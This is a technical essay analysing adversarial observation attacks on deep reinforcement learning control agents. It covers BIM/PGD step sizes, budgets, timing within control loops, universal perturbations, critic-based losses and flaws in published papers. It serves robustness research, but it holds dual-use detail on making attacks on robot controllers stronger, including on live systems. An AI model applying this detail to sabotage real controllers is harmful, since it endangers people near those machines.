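Ali and colleagues adapt the step size because, they argue, the momentum version may not converge with a constant step. Yet they report that the momentum version performed best of the three in tests on Atari games and a MuJoCo walker, and that momentum was especially useful in targeted attacks and continuous environments. Their results therefore support momentum more than they support adaptive steps, at least for agents like these.

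A simple rule of thumb, usually credited to Mądry and colleagues, sets $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon/N$, so the ratio $N\alpha/\varepsilon$ is 2.5 for any number of iterations. If an attack starts at the clean input, a coordinate can move three quarters of the way to the wrong edge and still reach the right one. An attack that starts at a random point needs a ratio of at most 2 to reach any corner directly, which leaves some distance for corrections. With few iterations, the rule makes the steps too long. At $N = 2$ each step is longer than the budget itself, and the rule becomes sensible only with about ten iterations or more.

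### Settings in published work

Few papers discuss the ratio, but readers can calculate it from the settings the papers report. For example, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares PGD and other attacks with its own variant, DAPGD, on simulated cars in three continuous-control navigation tasks. DAPGD measures the change in the whole distribution of actions.

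| Source | Use | ε | α | N | αN/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | BIM on images | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Kim | BIM, sample code | 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 | 1 |
| Kim | PGD, sample code | 8/255 | 4/255 | 2 | 1 |
| Kim | PGD, later sample | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Kim | PGD with a Euclidean budget, sample code | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | training robust PPO agents | varies | ε/10 | 10 | 1 |
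| Zhang and colleagues | training robust DDPG agents | varies | ε/5 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD on Atari agents | 1/255 | typically ε/N | 10 or 50 | 1 |
| Duan and colleagues | PGD and DAPGD on simulated cars | 0.1 | 2/255 | 50 | 3.9 |
| Duan and colleagues | PGD and DAPGD on simulated cars | 0.1 | 2/255 | 100 | 7.8 |

Kim's sample lines show how to call the library, but they are poor settings to copy. The Euclidean example can move an image by at most 0.4 when the budget is 1. The two-step PGD example is hardly better, because each step is half the budget, the same proportion that made the two-variable attack cycle.

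Work on control often uses a ratio of exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues do so in their attack on Atari agents because steps of $\varepsilon/N$ along the sign of the gradient guarantee that the final observation stays within the box. Clipping gives the same guarantee and still allows spare steps. Having no spare steps weakens the attack more when the gradient signs change often, and for a nearly linear policy the effect may be negligible. During training, Zhang and colleagues also add random noise to the gradient, which makes sign reversals more likely.

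Their check on the number of iterations has a related weakness. They attacked their most robust Atari agents with 50 iterations as well as 10, and the scores fell no further. If the step size was $\varepsilon/N$ in both cases, the longer attack took smaller steps but could move no farther in total than the shorter one. The choice of agents also limited the check. For Pong and Freeway, the researchers had already proved that no perturbation within the budget could change any of the agent's actions during the test episodes, and for BankHeist they had proved it for 98.4% of actions. A longer attack had much chance of doing better only on RoadRunner, where the figure was 47.5%.

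Varying the two quantities separately is more informative. Doubling $N$ with $\alpha$ fixed shows whether the total distance the attack could move was too short. Doubling $N$ while halving $\alpha$ shows whether the steps were too coarse. If neither change increases $J$, the settings are probably adequate for that starting point, although the attack may still be stuck in a poor local maximum.

Duan and colleagues in effect ran the first of these checks when they kept $\alpha$ at 2/255 and raised $N$ from 50 to 100. The agents' average reward under plain PGD fell further in all three tasks, even though the ratio of 3.9 at 50 iterations should already have been ample. This is probably because their version of PGD compares actions sampled at random from the policy, which makes the sign of the gradient partly random. If a coordinate's signs were completely random, its typical displacement after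 $N$ steps would be $\alpha\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\alpha N$, so it would cover about 55% of the budget after 50 iterations and 78% after 100. DAPGD needs no sampled actions, and the extra iterations made a clear difference to it in only one of the three tasks.

The clipping line in their printed algorithm mistakenly adds the clipped change to the current observation instead of the clean one. If followed literally, this could move a coordinate outside the box by the third iteration. The ratios in the table assume that the code uses the clean observation.

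### What a budget means for a state vector

A step of 2/255 is two brightness levels of an 8-bit image. Duan and colleagues applied it to observations that combine lidar, an accelerometer, a speedometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, where 255 has no special meaning. Using a step size from image work is harmless if the budget is also similar to those used for images, but budgets in control vary widely between tasks.

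Zhang and colleagues used the budgets in the next table. Ant is a four-legged robot, Inverted Pendulum is a cart that balances a pole, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. The last column shows the ratio that 50 steps of 2/255 would give for each budget.

| Task | Budget ε | αN/ε with α = 2/255 and N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 5.2 |
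| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5.2 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | 0.26 |

On Reacher, the attack would use at most about a quarter of its budget, so the agent would look more robust than it is. Setting $\alpha$ as a fraction of $\varepsilon$ avoids this. Zhang and colleagues did so in training, raising the budget gradually from zero and increasing the step size in proportion.

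These budgets apply to normalised observations. In the DDPG experiments, the researchers divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, calculated from the observations of an ordinary, unattacked DDPG agent. Hopper's budget of 0.075 therefore means 0.075 standard deviations. If the torso angle had a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, for example, the attacker could change it by up to 0.00375 radians, or about a fifth of a degree. The attacker could change a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 2 radians per second by up to 0.15 radians per second.

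Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of coordinate $i$. In raw units, the box extends by $\varepsilon\sigma_i$ on either side of the true value, and one iteration moves the coordinate by $\alpha\sigma_i$. The ratio of $N$ steps to the box's half-width is therefore $\alpha N/\varepsilon$ for every coordinate, because $\sigma_i$ cancels. An attacker who works in raw units must scale both the box and the step by $\sigma_i$. With one raw step size for all coordinates, the attack could overshoot in an angle while barely moving a velocity.

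Image researchers often follow the opposite convention. Kim tells users to put any normalisation inside the model, so the budget applies to the input before normalisation. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow quite different perturbations in the two fields.

Normalisation makes the coordinates comparable, but it doesn't make the budget realistic. The standard deviation measures how much a reading varies while the agent moves, which isn't necessarily related to the sensor's accuracy. For example, a gyroscope's readings may vary less when a robot walks smoothly, but the gyroscope is no more accurate. If the budget is meant to represent measurement error, it is better to set a separate $\varepsilon_i$ for each coordinate from the sensor's specifications. BIM can handle such a box if each coordinate's step is proportional to its $\varepsilon_i$.

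Normalisation also makes the physical size of the budget depend on whose data set the scale. An agent with an erratic gait produces observations with larger standard deviations than a steady one, so if each agent were normalised by its own statistics, the same $\varepsilon$ would allow larger physical errors against the erratic agent. Using one baseline agent's statistics for all agents, as in the DDPG experiments, gives them the same perturbation limits in physical units.

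Comparisons across tasks also need caution, because the largest budget in the table is 30 times the smallest. Reacher's budget allows a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, which is a gross error, while Walker2d's allows only 0.05. Reacher may need a much larger perturbation to do serious harm because its arm is on a fixed base and can't end the episode by falling, as a walking robot can. An appendix gives Hopper's PPO budget as 0.05, which looks like a misprint because the main text lists the same results under 0.075.

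### How many iterations fit into a time step

In a simulator, the attacker can pause the simulation to run as many iterations as he likes, so the limit is the experiment's total computing time. Zhang and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient for training their PPO and DDPG agents. Total training time did not grow tenfold, because in many environments the simulation took longer than the updates to a small policy network. With their larger Atari networks, training on the same graphics card took about 15 hours for an ordinary agent and 40 hours for one whose training included solving the attack problem by gradient steps.

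An intruder who attacks a running system has to finish before the controller needs its next observation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, defined the time available as

$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{\text{frame rate}} - \text{response time},$$

where the response time covers the policy's own computation and the execution of its action. For a PPO agent on Walker2d they measured about 0.0079 seconds, and one FGSM step took 0.00031 seconds on a workstation with a graphics card.

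They did not time BIM, but if its running time is proportional to the number of iterations, roughly 25 iterations would fit into one time step of Walker2d. That is enough for a reasonable attack, since 24 steps of $\varepsilon/8$ have a total length of three times $\varepsilon$. The ten iterations that Zhang and colleagues used would fit easily, while fifty would take about two time steps and a hundred about four. The estimate depends on the hardware and the loss, because a loss that uses both a policy and a critic takes more computation than one that uses a single network.

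The size of the observation has little effect on the time per step. An FGSM step on Humanoid took 0.00035 seconds, only slightly longer than on Walker2d, even though Humanoid's observation has about 20 times as many numbers. Atari agents act less often but have slower networks. On Pong, FGSM took 0.0013 seconds against a DQN agent, which chooses among discrete actions by their estimated values, and 0.0021 seconds against a PPO agent. By the same arithmetic, only about twelve iterations would fit between frames for the DQN agent and about seven for the PPO agent.

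Tekgul and colleagues argue that iterative attacks are impossible in a live system because they need to query the agent with several altered versions of the current state and reset the environment. This objection applies to an attacker who can test perturbations only on the victim itself. A white-box attacker can copy the network and run BIM on the copy, and Tekgul and colleagues assume this access for their own attacks. They also point out that FGSM must rewrite the agent's memory. This is an obstacle in Atari, where the policy reads several stored frames together, but not in their two MuJoCo tasks, where the policy reads only the current observation.

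### Computing the perturbation in advance

Their way round the time limit is a universal perturbation, a single vector $\eta$ that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to every observation. The simplest version adapts a method by Xiao and colleagues, who averaged the gradient over the first states of an episode, took one sign step, and used the result for the rest of the episode. On Walker2d this calculation took 0.02 seconds, more than two time steps, so the attacker would have had to pause the environment. Tekgul and colleagues moved the calculation to an earlier, recorded episode. For continuous control they used the critic's value estimate $V$, which gives

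$$\eta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_s V(s_i)\Big)$$

for $k$ recorded states. This is FGSM applied to an average over many states instead of to one.

The other version searches more thoroughly. The attacker records one episode, copies the critic, and keeps the recorded states that matter most for the outcome. The algorithm goes through these states one by one. If the current perturbation doesn't lower the critic's estimate for a state by a set margin, the algorithm looks for the smallest addition that does, then limits the total perturbation to the budget. It stops when the perturbation works on 95% of the states or after a maximum number of passes.

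| Method | Preparation, Walker2d | Preparation, Humanoid | Time per observation, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | none | 0.00031 s |
| Averaged gradient, earlier episode | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 0.000029 s |
| Search over recorded states | 8.75 s | 35.86 s | 0.000029 s |

During the attack, the attacker only has to add the perturbation, which takes about a tenth as long as an FGSM step. The iterations also no longer have to finish within a time step, so the attacker could run BIM on the averaged objective for thousands of iterations before the episode begins, although Tekgul and colleagues did not test this.

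The drawback is that a universal perturbation cannot respond to what the robot is doing. If a walker tips forwards at one moment and backwards at the next, the most harmful false reading may change sign, but a universal perturbation keeps the same sign. It acts like a constant error in every sensor, such as poor calibration might cause. This restriction did not always make the attack weaker in the experiments. FGSM was the most effective attack on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the universal perturbation found by search did more damage than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above. Those budgets are more than twice the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues, who trained the agents, used for the same task.

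## What the attack maximises when the output is a continuous action

A continuous action such as a torque has no correct label, so an attacker has to replace the classification loss with another quantity $J$ for BIM to increase. Most substitutes measure how much the action changes, while others use a critic to estimate how much the change will reduce the reward. In the formulas below, $s$ is the true observation, $x$ is the false one that BIM adjusts, and the clean action $\pi(s)$ is the one the policy would take without interference.

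### Distance from the clean action

The simplest substitute treats the clean action as if it were the correct label and measures the squared distance from it:

$$J(x) = \|\pi(x) - \pi(s)\|^2, \qquad \nabla_x J = 2\left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \big(\pi(x) - \pi(s)\big).$$

The attacker needs only the policy network. The clean and perturbed actions are the same at the clean input, so the gradient there is zero and the attack has to start slightly away from that input.

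Suppose a policy computes a single action as $a = 0.5x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$, and the budget is 0.1. Raising $x_1$ and $x_3$ by 0.1 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 increases the action by $0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35$. The opposite perturbation decreases it by 0.35, and no other perturbation in the box changes it more. Because the slopes are the same everywhere, one sign step of length 0.1 reaches the best corner, and further iterations don't help. For a single action, BIM can beat a one-step attack only if the policy's slopes change sign within the box. With several actions, iteration can help even if the policy is linear, because the gradient weights each action's slopes by how far that action has already moved.

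Squared distance weights a change equally in every action coordinate and in both directions. Weighting the coordinates equally is questionable when they have different units, as in the simulated cars that Duan and colleagues attacked, which take a velocity and a steering angle.

For stochastic policies, a common version of the loss compares an action sampled at $s$ with one sampled at $x$. This sampling made the gradient signs partly random in their PGD tests. A white-box attacker can avoid that randomness by comparing the means, which the network outputs directly.

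Duan and colleagues add that an agent can counteract an attack on one sampled action by choosing a neighbouring action. This argument is less convincing for a Gaussian policy, because shifting the mean moves the neighbouring actions too.

### Distance between action distributions

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, compares whole distributions. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a Gaussian policy whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state, this is

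$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_x - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_x - \mu_s).$$

The formula divides each action's squared change by that action's variance. If one torque has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another 0.5, the same shift counts 25 times as much in the first. This weighting makes sense if training has left the least randomness in the actions that need the most precision, which is not guaranteed. DDPG has no covariance, so the researchers set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, and the loss becomes squared distance again. Their algorithm adds random noise to the gradient, takes the sign and clips, so under a maximum-norm budget it is BIM with a noisy gradient.

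They motivate the attack with a theorem. It concerns the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The most value that an attacker can take from the agent is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

times the largest such distance between the clean and perturbed action distributions, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$. No attack could cost more than 200 $R_{\max}$ anyway, because discounted returns lie between −100 and 100 times $R_{\max}$. The theorem is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. It also works in one direction only: a small change in the action distribution guarantees limited harm, but a large change may be harmless. This supports keeping action changes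 small as a defence better than it supports maximising them as an attack.

DAPGD, the attack by Duan and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$J(x) = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a|x)\,\pi(a|s)}\; da .$$

The integral is 1 for identical distributions, so the distance is zero. For Gaussians with the same covariance, the distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The two gradients then have the same signs everywhere, so BIM takes identical steps with either loss from the same starting point.

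Duan and colleagues nevertheless report that the Bhattacharyya distance gave lower rewards than the KL divergence at every iteration count they tried. This gap could be a real effect if their policies adjust the covariance to the observation. If they don't, it must come from chance or a difference in the code.

When the covariance does depend on the observation, as it usually does in SAC, the two losses can favour different perturbations. Suppose that a single action has a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the attacker can cause one of two changes:

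| Effect of the false observation | KL divergence | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 0.4, standard deviation stays at 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Mean stays the same, standard deviation shrinks to 0.05 | 6.1 | 0.38 |

The KL divergence is larger for the second change, the reduction in variance, which only makes the agent more consistent and probably does it little harm. This change has no effect if the agent always takes the mean action after training. The Bhattacharyya distance is larger for the shift in the mean, so it seems the better choice for such policies.

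### Aiming at a chosen action

An attacker who knows which action would do damage can try to bring it about. If the target is $a^*$, the loss and its gradient are

$$J(x) = -\|\pi(x) - a^*\|^2, \qquad \nabla_x J = -2\left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \big(\pi(x) - a^*\big).$$

A targeted attack's gradient does not generally vanish at the clean input, but the target action must be harmful at that moment and the attack must be able to reach it. Ali and colleagues left targeted attacks on the MuJoCo walker out of their experiments because most methods could not produce randomly chosen target actions with the required average error of less than 0.1 across the walker's torques. If the random torques are uniform between −1 and 1, each lies on average 0.5 away from a clean torque of zero, and 1 away from a clean torque at either limit. It is unsurprising that attacks with a budget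 of 8/255 per coordinate could rarely move six torques that far in prescribed directions, though an attack that misses its target can still do harm by moving the action towards it.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a SAC agent that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using a target drawn at random within 0.00005 of the clean action. The attack will normally overshoot such a close target by a wide margin. The target is there to make the gradient nonzero and give it a random direction among those that affect the policy's output. This works because the attack takes only one step. With BIM, the second step would usually head back towards the target, and the attack would end up close to the clean action.

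### What cross-entropy computes on torques

Ali and colleagues say that their loss can be cross-entropy or mean squared error, and that they used PyTorch's cross-entropy function for the gradient-based attacks. Their experiments include a PPO agent that outputs a list of torques to control the walker. Cross-entropy is a loss for classifiers, so we need to work out what it would compute from those torques.

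PyTorch's function expects a score for each class, together with either the number of the correct class or a list of class probabilities. Suppose that the code passes the perturbed torques $z = \pi(x)$ as scores and the clean torques $a = \pi(s)$ as probabilities. The result is

$$J = -\sum_i a_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = -a_i + p_i\sum_j a_j .$$

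The "probabilities" $a_i$ can be negative and need not add up to 1. The function can still be computed, but it no longer measures a distance between actions. The slopes in the last formula always add up to zero, so the loss can push some torques up only by pushing others down. A false observation that raised all six torques equally would leave $J$ unchanged, even though it might make the walker fall.

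The result is sometimes sensible by accident. If the clean torques add up to zero, the slopes are $-a_i$, and the attack pushes every torque towards the opposite sign. In other cases the loss is useless. For example, two clean torques of 0.5 each give a zero gradient at the start. With a single action, such as the force on the cart in Inverted Pendulum, $p$ is always 1 and the loss is always zero, so BIM never changes the input.

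If the code instead passes the index of the largest torque as the correct class, the attack only lowers that torque relative to the others. Either version might still topple a walker, since many disturbances would. Mean squared error avoids these problems.

### Why a larger change can do less harm

In this example, the earlier linear policy, whose action can change by at most 0.35, has a clean action of 0.4. The value of an action $a$ in the current state is $Q = -(a - 0.5)^2$, so the best action is 0.5 and the value falls with the square of the error.

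| Action | Change from the clean action | Cost (−Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2025 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1600 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.0625 |

The attacker can reach both 0.05 and 0.75, which are equally far from the clean action of 0.4, but 0.05 harms the agent more than three times as much. Because their squared distances are equal, which one the attack finds depends on where it starts. Moving the action to 0.1 is a smaller change than moving it to 0.75 but does more harm. Moving it to 0.6 does no additional harm, and moving it to 0.5 helps the agent.

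Ali and colleagues' results on the walker show a similar gap. They counted an attack as successful at a time step if it changed the torques by more than 0.1 on average. Against an agent trained with a defence called ATLA, one of their attacks succeeded at every time step, but the agent still scored 321 on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an older method from image classification, succeeded at only 82% of time steps when limited to 20 iterations but cut the score to −7. The comparison is imperfect because they measured the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by Euclidean length. They acknowledge that their own attacks distract the agent without causing the worst actions.

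Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, object to action-distance losses for the same reason, arguing that an agent can often take a different action and do about as well in the long run. Their attack uses reinforcement learning to find which coordinates of the observation matter most for the victim's return, and perturbs those more strongly. However, the sign of an action-distance gradient still determines the direction in which each coordinate moves. In the quadratic example, such an attack could concentrate on the right coordinates and still push the action towards 0.75.

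The formula that divides the budget also doesn't match its description. Under that description, the share $\beta$ of the budget that goes to an important coordinate should approach 1 when important coordinates dominate. As printed, $\beta$ is the sigmoid of a ratio between 0 and 1, so it always lies between 0.5 and 0.73.

### Asking the critic

A critic for $Q$ lets the attacker minimise the estimated return directly. The loss is $J(x) = -Q(s, \pi(x))$, and BIM becomes

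$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{s,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_k} Q(s, \pi(x_k))\big)\big\}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x Q(s, \pi(x)) = \left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi(x)} .$$

The attack uses the critic to find which change of action would lower the return, and the policy network's gradients to find how to produce that change. In the quadratic example, $Q$ rises with the action at 0.4, so the attack lowers the action and correctly ends at 0.05.

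The first argument of $Q$ stays fixed at the true observation $s$. In the 2020 paper that introduced MAD, Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik and colleagues had used the gradient of $Q(x, \pi(x))$ instead. That gradient has an extra term, $\partial Q/\partial x$, which describes how the return would change if the robot were really in the state that the false observation describes, but the attacker can't put the robot in that state.

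A small example shows the damage this term can do. Let the observation be a single number, the lean of the torso, whose true value is 0. The policy outputs $\pi(x) = 0.5 + x$, and the critic is

$$Q(s,a) = -3s - (a-1)^2,$$

so that leaning is bad and the best action is 1. Without an attack the action is 0.5 and $Q$ is −0.25. The slope of $Q(x,\pi(x))$ at $x = 0$ is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so an attacker who follows it raises $x$ to make the robot appear to lean. With a budget of 0.1, the action becomes 0.6 and its true value is −0.16. The attack has helped the agent. In the corrected version only the second term remains and the slope is 1. The attacker lowers $x$, the action becomes 0.4, and its value falls to −0.36.

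Pattanaik and colleagues partly made up for the error by trying random points along the gradient and choosing among them by the correct criterion, $Q(s, \pi(x))$. Here that would not have helped, because every point within the budget in the wrong direction is better for the agent than no attack. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful in their tests.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) supports the correction theoretically by deriving the gradient of the agent's whole return with respect to the attacker's choices. In that gradient, $Q$ takes the true state and only the policy receives the false one. This $Q$ is also the expected return when the attack continues at later time steps. A critic from ordinary training estimates the return when the agent acts undisturbed after the current step, so it may misidentify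 which action does the most damage under a sustained attack.

Schott and colleagues use the corrected form in a one-step attack on their SAC agent. They apply stop-gradient to the observation inside the critic, so the gradient computation treats it as a constant. An iterative version of this attack has to store the clean observation and pass it to the critic at every iteration. If the code instead applies stop-gradient to the current false observation $x_k$, the extra term still disappears, but from the second iteration onwards the critic evaluates the action as if the robot were in the false state.

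Even the corrected loss can fail. DDPG trains its policy to choose the action with the highest $Q$. If the policy does this perfectly and the best action lies inside the permitted range, $Q$ is flat around the clean action, so the attack starts with a zero gradient. The gradient also only shows how $Q$ changes near the current action. If the robot in the quadratic example fell over whenever the action exceeded 0.7, the worst reachable action would be 0.75, but an attack that started at 0.4 would still move towards 0.05.

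### Why V is the wrong critic

PPO trains a critic for the state value $V$, which does not take an action as input. Zhang and colleagues extended Pattanaik and colleagues' attack to PPO by minimising $V(x)$, and they report that this typically works poorly. The attack finds the nearby state with the lowest value, but the attacker needs the false observation that makes the policy take the worst action in the true state.

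For a deterministic policy, $V(x)$ equals $Q(x, \pi(x))$, so minimising $V$ repeats the error in the uncorrected critic attack. The gradient of $V(x)$ doesn't contain the slopes of the policy network, so two agents with the same critic would receive the same perturbation, however differently they reacted to it. The universal perturbations that Tekgul and colleagues computed for continuous control have the same flaw, since they also lower $V$. The loss gives no reason to expect these perturbations to cause bad actions, but their success on Walker2d shows that an observation that looks like a bad state can still cause one.

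### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues train a new critic for the attack to avoid depending on the one from training. They call the method Robust Sarsa, after Sarsa, an algorithm that learns action values from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action.

The attacker runs the victim without interference and records batches of such sequences $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i, a'_i)$. He then trains a network $Q_\theta$ to minimise

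$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q_\theta(s'_i, a'_i) - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big(Q_\theta(s_i, \hat a) - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum makes the critic consistent with experience, meaning that the value it gives an action should equal the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next action. The victim's policy stays fixed, so the critic is easier to learn than it would be if the policy were changing.

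The second sum penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply between an action and its close neighbours, for example those within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. The critic is also a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples of its own. Without the penalty, the attack might find an action that barely affects the robot but to which the critic wrongly gives a very low value. The algorithm gradually widens the neighbourhood during training. It also replaces the maximum with an upper bound computed from the network's weights, which avoids searching for the worst neighbour. The corrected attack then uses the trained critic.

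In the researchers' tests, the penalty made a large difference to some agents. The table shows the average reward of ordinarily trained agents over 50 attacked episodes. A lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Agent | Critic without the penalty | Critic with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 700 | 336 |
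| DDPG, Hopper | 1,362 | 606 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 951 | 959 |

The penalty strengthened the attack on five of the eight agents. On Humanoid and Reacher, the critic without it gave a stronger attack, and on the DDPG walker there was almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that gave the strongest attack. Such a search should include $\lambda = 0$.

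Robust Sarsa has a weakness with deterministic policies. If the victim always takes the same action in a given state, the recordings contain no direct evidence of what other actions would do there. The critic must infer this from similar states, unless the attacker adds random noise to the actions while recording. Even with noise, the recordings mostly cover actions close to the victim's own and states from normal operation, so the critic's estimates are likely to be least reliable once the attack has pushed the robot into an unusual posture.

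Zhang and colleagues also combine the two approaches in a hybrid attack, which minimises

$$w\,Q_\theta(s, \pi(x)) - (1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The researchers advise choosing $w$ to roughly balance the two terms, and say that it is typically close to 1 because $Q$ may be much larger than the other term. But under this formula, a large $Q$ requires a small $w$. If $Q$ is around 300 and the divergence around 3, the terms balance at about $w = 0.01$. The researchers tried different weights and reported the lowest reward, so the advice matters less.

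### Saturated outputs

Many policies keep their actions between −1 and 1 by passing the last layer's output $z$ through the hyperbolic tangent, $a = \tanh(z)$. The slope of this function is $1 - a^2$, so the gradient of every loss that depends on the action contains this factor. The factor falls from 1 at $z = 0$ to about 0.01 at $z = 3$, where the action is 0.995.

With a single action, this has little effect on BIM, because a small positive factor does not change the sign of the gradient. An attack that follows the raw gradient would take steps a hundredth as long. BIM does stop working when the factor rounds to zero. At $z = 10$, single-precision arithmetic stores the action as exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and BIM does not change the input.

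With several actions, saturation also changes the direction of the attack. The gradient sums the actions' contributions, each multiplied by its own factor. If a knee torque is 0.995 and an ankle torque is 0.2, the ankle's factor is almost 100 times as large, so the attack will mostly change the ankle torque, even though reversing the knee torque might do far more damage.

Whether this matters depends on how far the attacker can move $z$. If the budget allows a shift of 0.5, the knee torque can only fall from 0.995 to 0.987, so saturation protects the agent. If the budget allows a shift of 4, the torque can fall to −0.76, although the gradient at the clean observation barely indicates that such a drop is possible. An agent with saturated outputs can therefore appear robust only because the attack failed to find an effective direction.

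Measuring the distance in $z$ instead of in the action removes the small factor, but this loss also counts changes that never reach the motors. Raising $z$ from 3 to 7 is as large a change as lowering it to −1, but it moves the torque by only 0.005. PPO policies often have a similar problem without a tanh, because the network outputs an unbounded mean and the environment clips the action afterwards. An attack that moves the mean from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the squared distance, but the motor receives a torque of 1 in both cases. Clipping the action before measuring the distance corrects this, but the gradient is then zero wherever the limit applies. It is safer to run the attack with both versions of the loss and keep the perturbation that changes the executed action more or, if a critic is available, the one with the lower estimated return.

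## Why the starting point matters

BIM starts at the clean input. If its loss measures distance from the clean action, the loss is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so BIM cannot take a first step.

### Why strict BIM never moves

For squared distance, the argument takes three lines:

$$J(x) = \|\pi(x) - \pi(s)\|^2$$

$$\nabla_x J(x) = 2\left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\pi(x) - \pi(s)\big), \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla_x J(s) = 0$$

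$$x_1 = \mathrm{Clip}_{s,\varepsilon}\{s + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(0)\} = s$$

The second iteration begins where the first did, so the attack returns the clean observation whatever the step size and number of iterations. The same happens with any smooth loss that has its minimum at the clean input. Zhang and colleagues point out the zero gradient for the KL divergence, which they use as an attack loss and as a training penalty, and conclude that plain gradient steps cannot solve the problem. Using the distance instead of its square doesn't help, because the loss then has a kink at the clean input, where automatic differentiation returns either zero or an undefined value, depending on how the code computes the square root.

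Attacks on image classifiers rarely have this problem. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct label, which is zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class. A clean image therefore almost always has a usable gradient, and the starting point may hardly matter. In a seven-step test on an image classifier, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found an accuracy of 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% when starting from the clean image.

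This makes it easy to carry the method over to control without noticing the difference. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the basic gradient formula as essentially unchanged when a policy replaces the classifier and a divergence replaces the classification loss. But if the attacker measures the divergence from the clean policy output, the formula gives no perturbation at the clean input.

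### A policy with one input

Take the policy $\pi(s) = \tanh(2s)$, with a true observation of 0.3 and a budget of 0.1. The clean action is 0.537.

| Starting point | End point | Action | Change in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.537 | 0 |
| slightly above 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.664 | 0.127 |
| slightly below 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.157 |

If the attack starts just above 0.3, the action is slightly larger than the clean one, so raising the observation increases the distance between them. Every later step also raises the observation, until clipping stops the attack at 0.4. If the attack starts just below 0.3, every step lowers the observation until clipping stops it at 0.2. The attack can't change sides later because it would have to pass through 0.3, where the loss is zero.

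The downward route is better for the attacker because the hyperbolic tangent gets flatter as its output approaches 1. The squared distance at 0.2 is about one and a half times the squared distance at 0.4. An attacker who happens to start on the upper side will not discover this, no matter how many iterations he runs.

The size of the initial shift matters little here because BIM uses only the sign of the gradient. A shift of 0.0001 and a shift of 0.05 in the same direction lead to the same end point. But single-precision numbers near 0.3 are about 0.00000003 apart, so a much smaller shift disappears in rounding and the attack stalls again.

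### The loss near the clean input

With more inputs, the attack has more than two directions to choose from. Let $A$ be the policy's Jacobian at the clean input, which is the matrix of slopes of every action with respect to every coordinate of the observation. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the action changes by about $A\eta$, so

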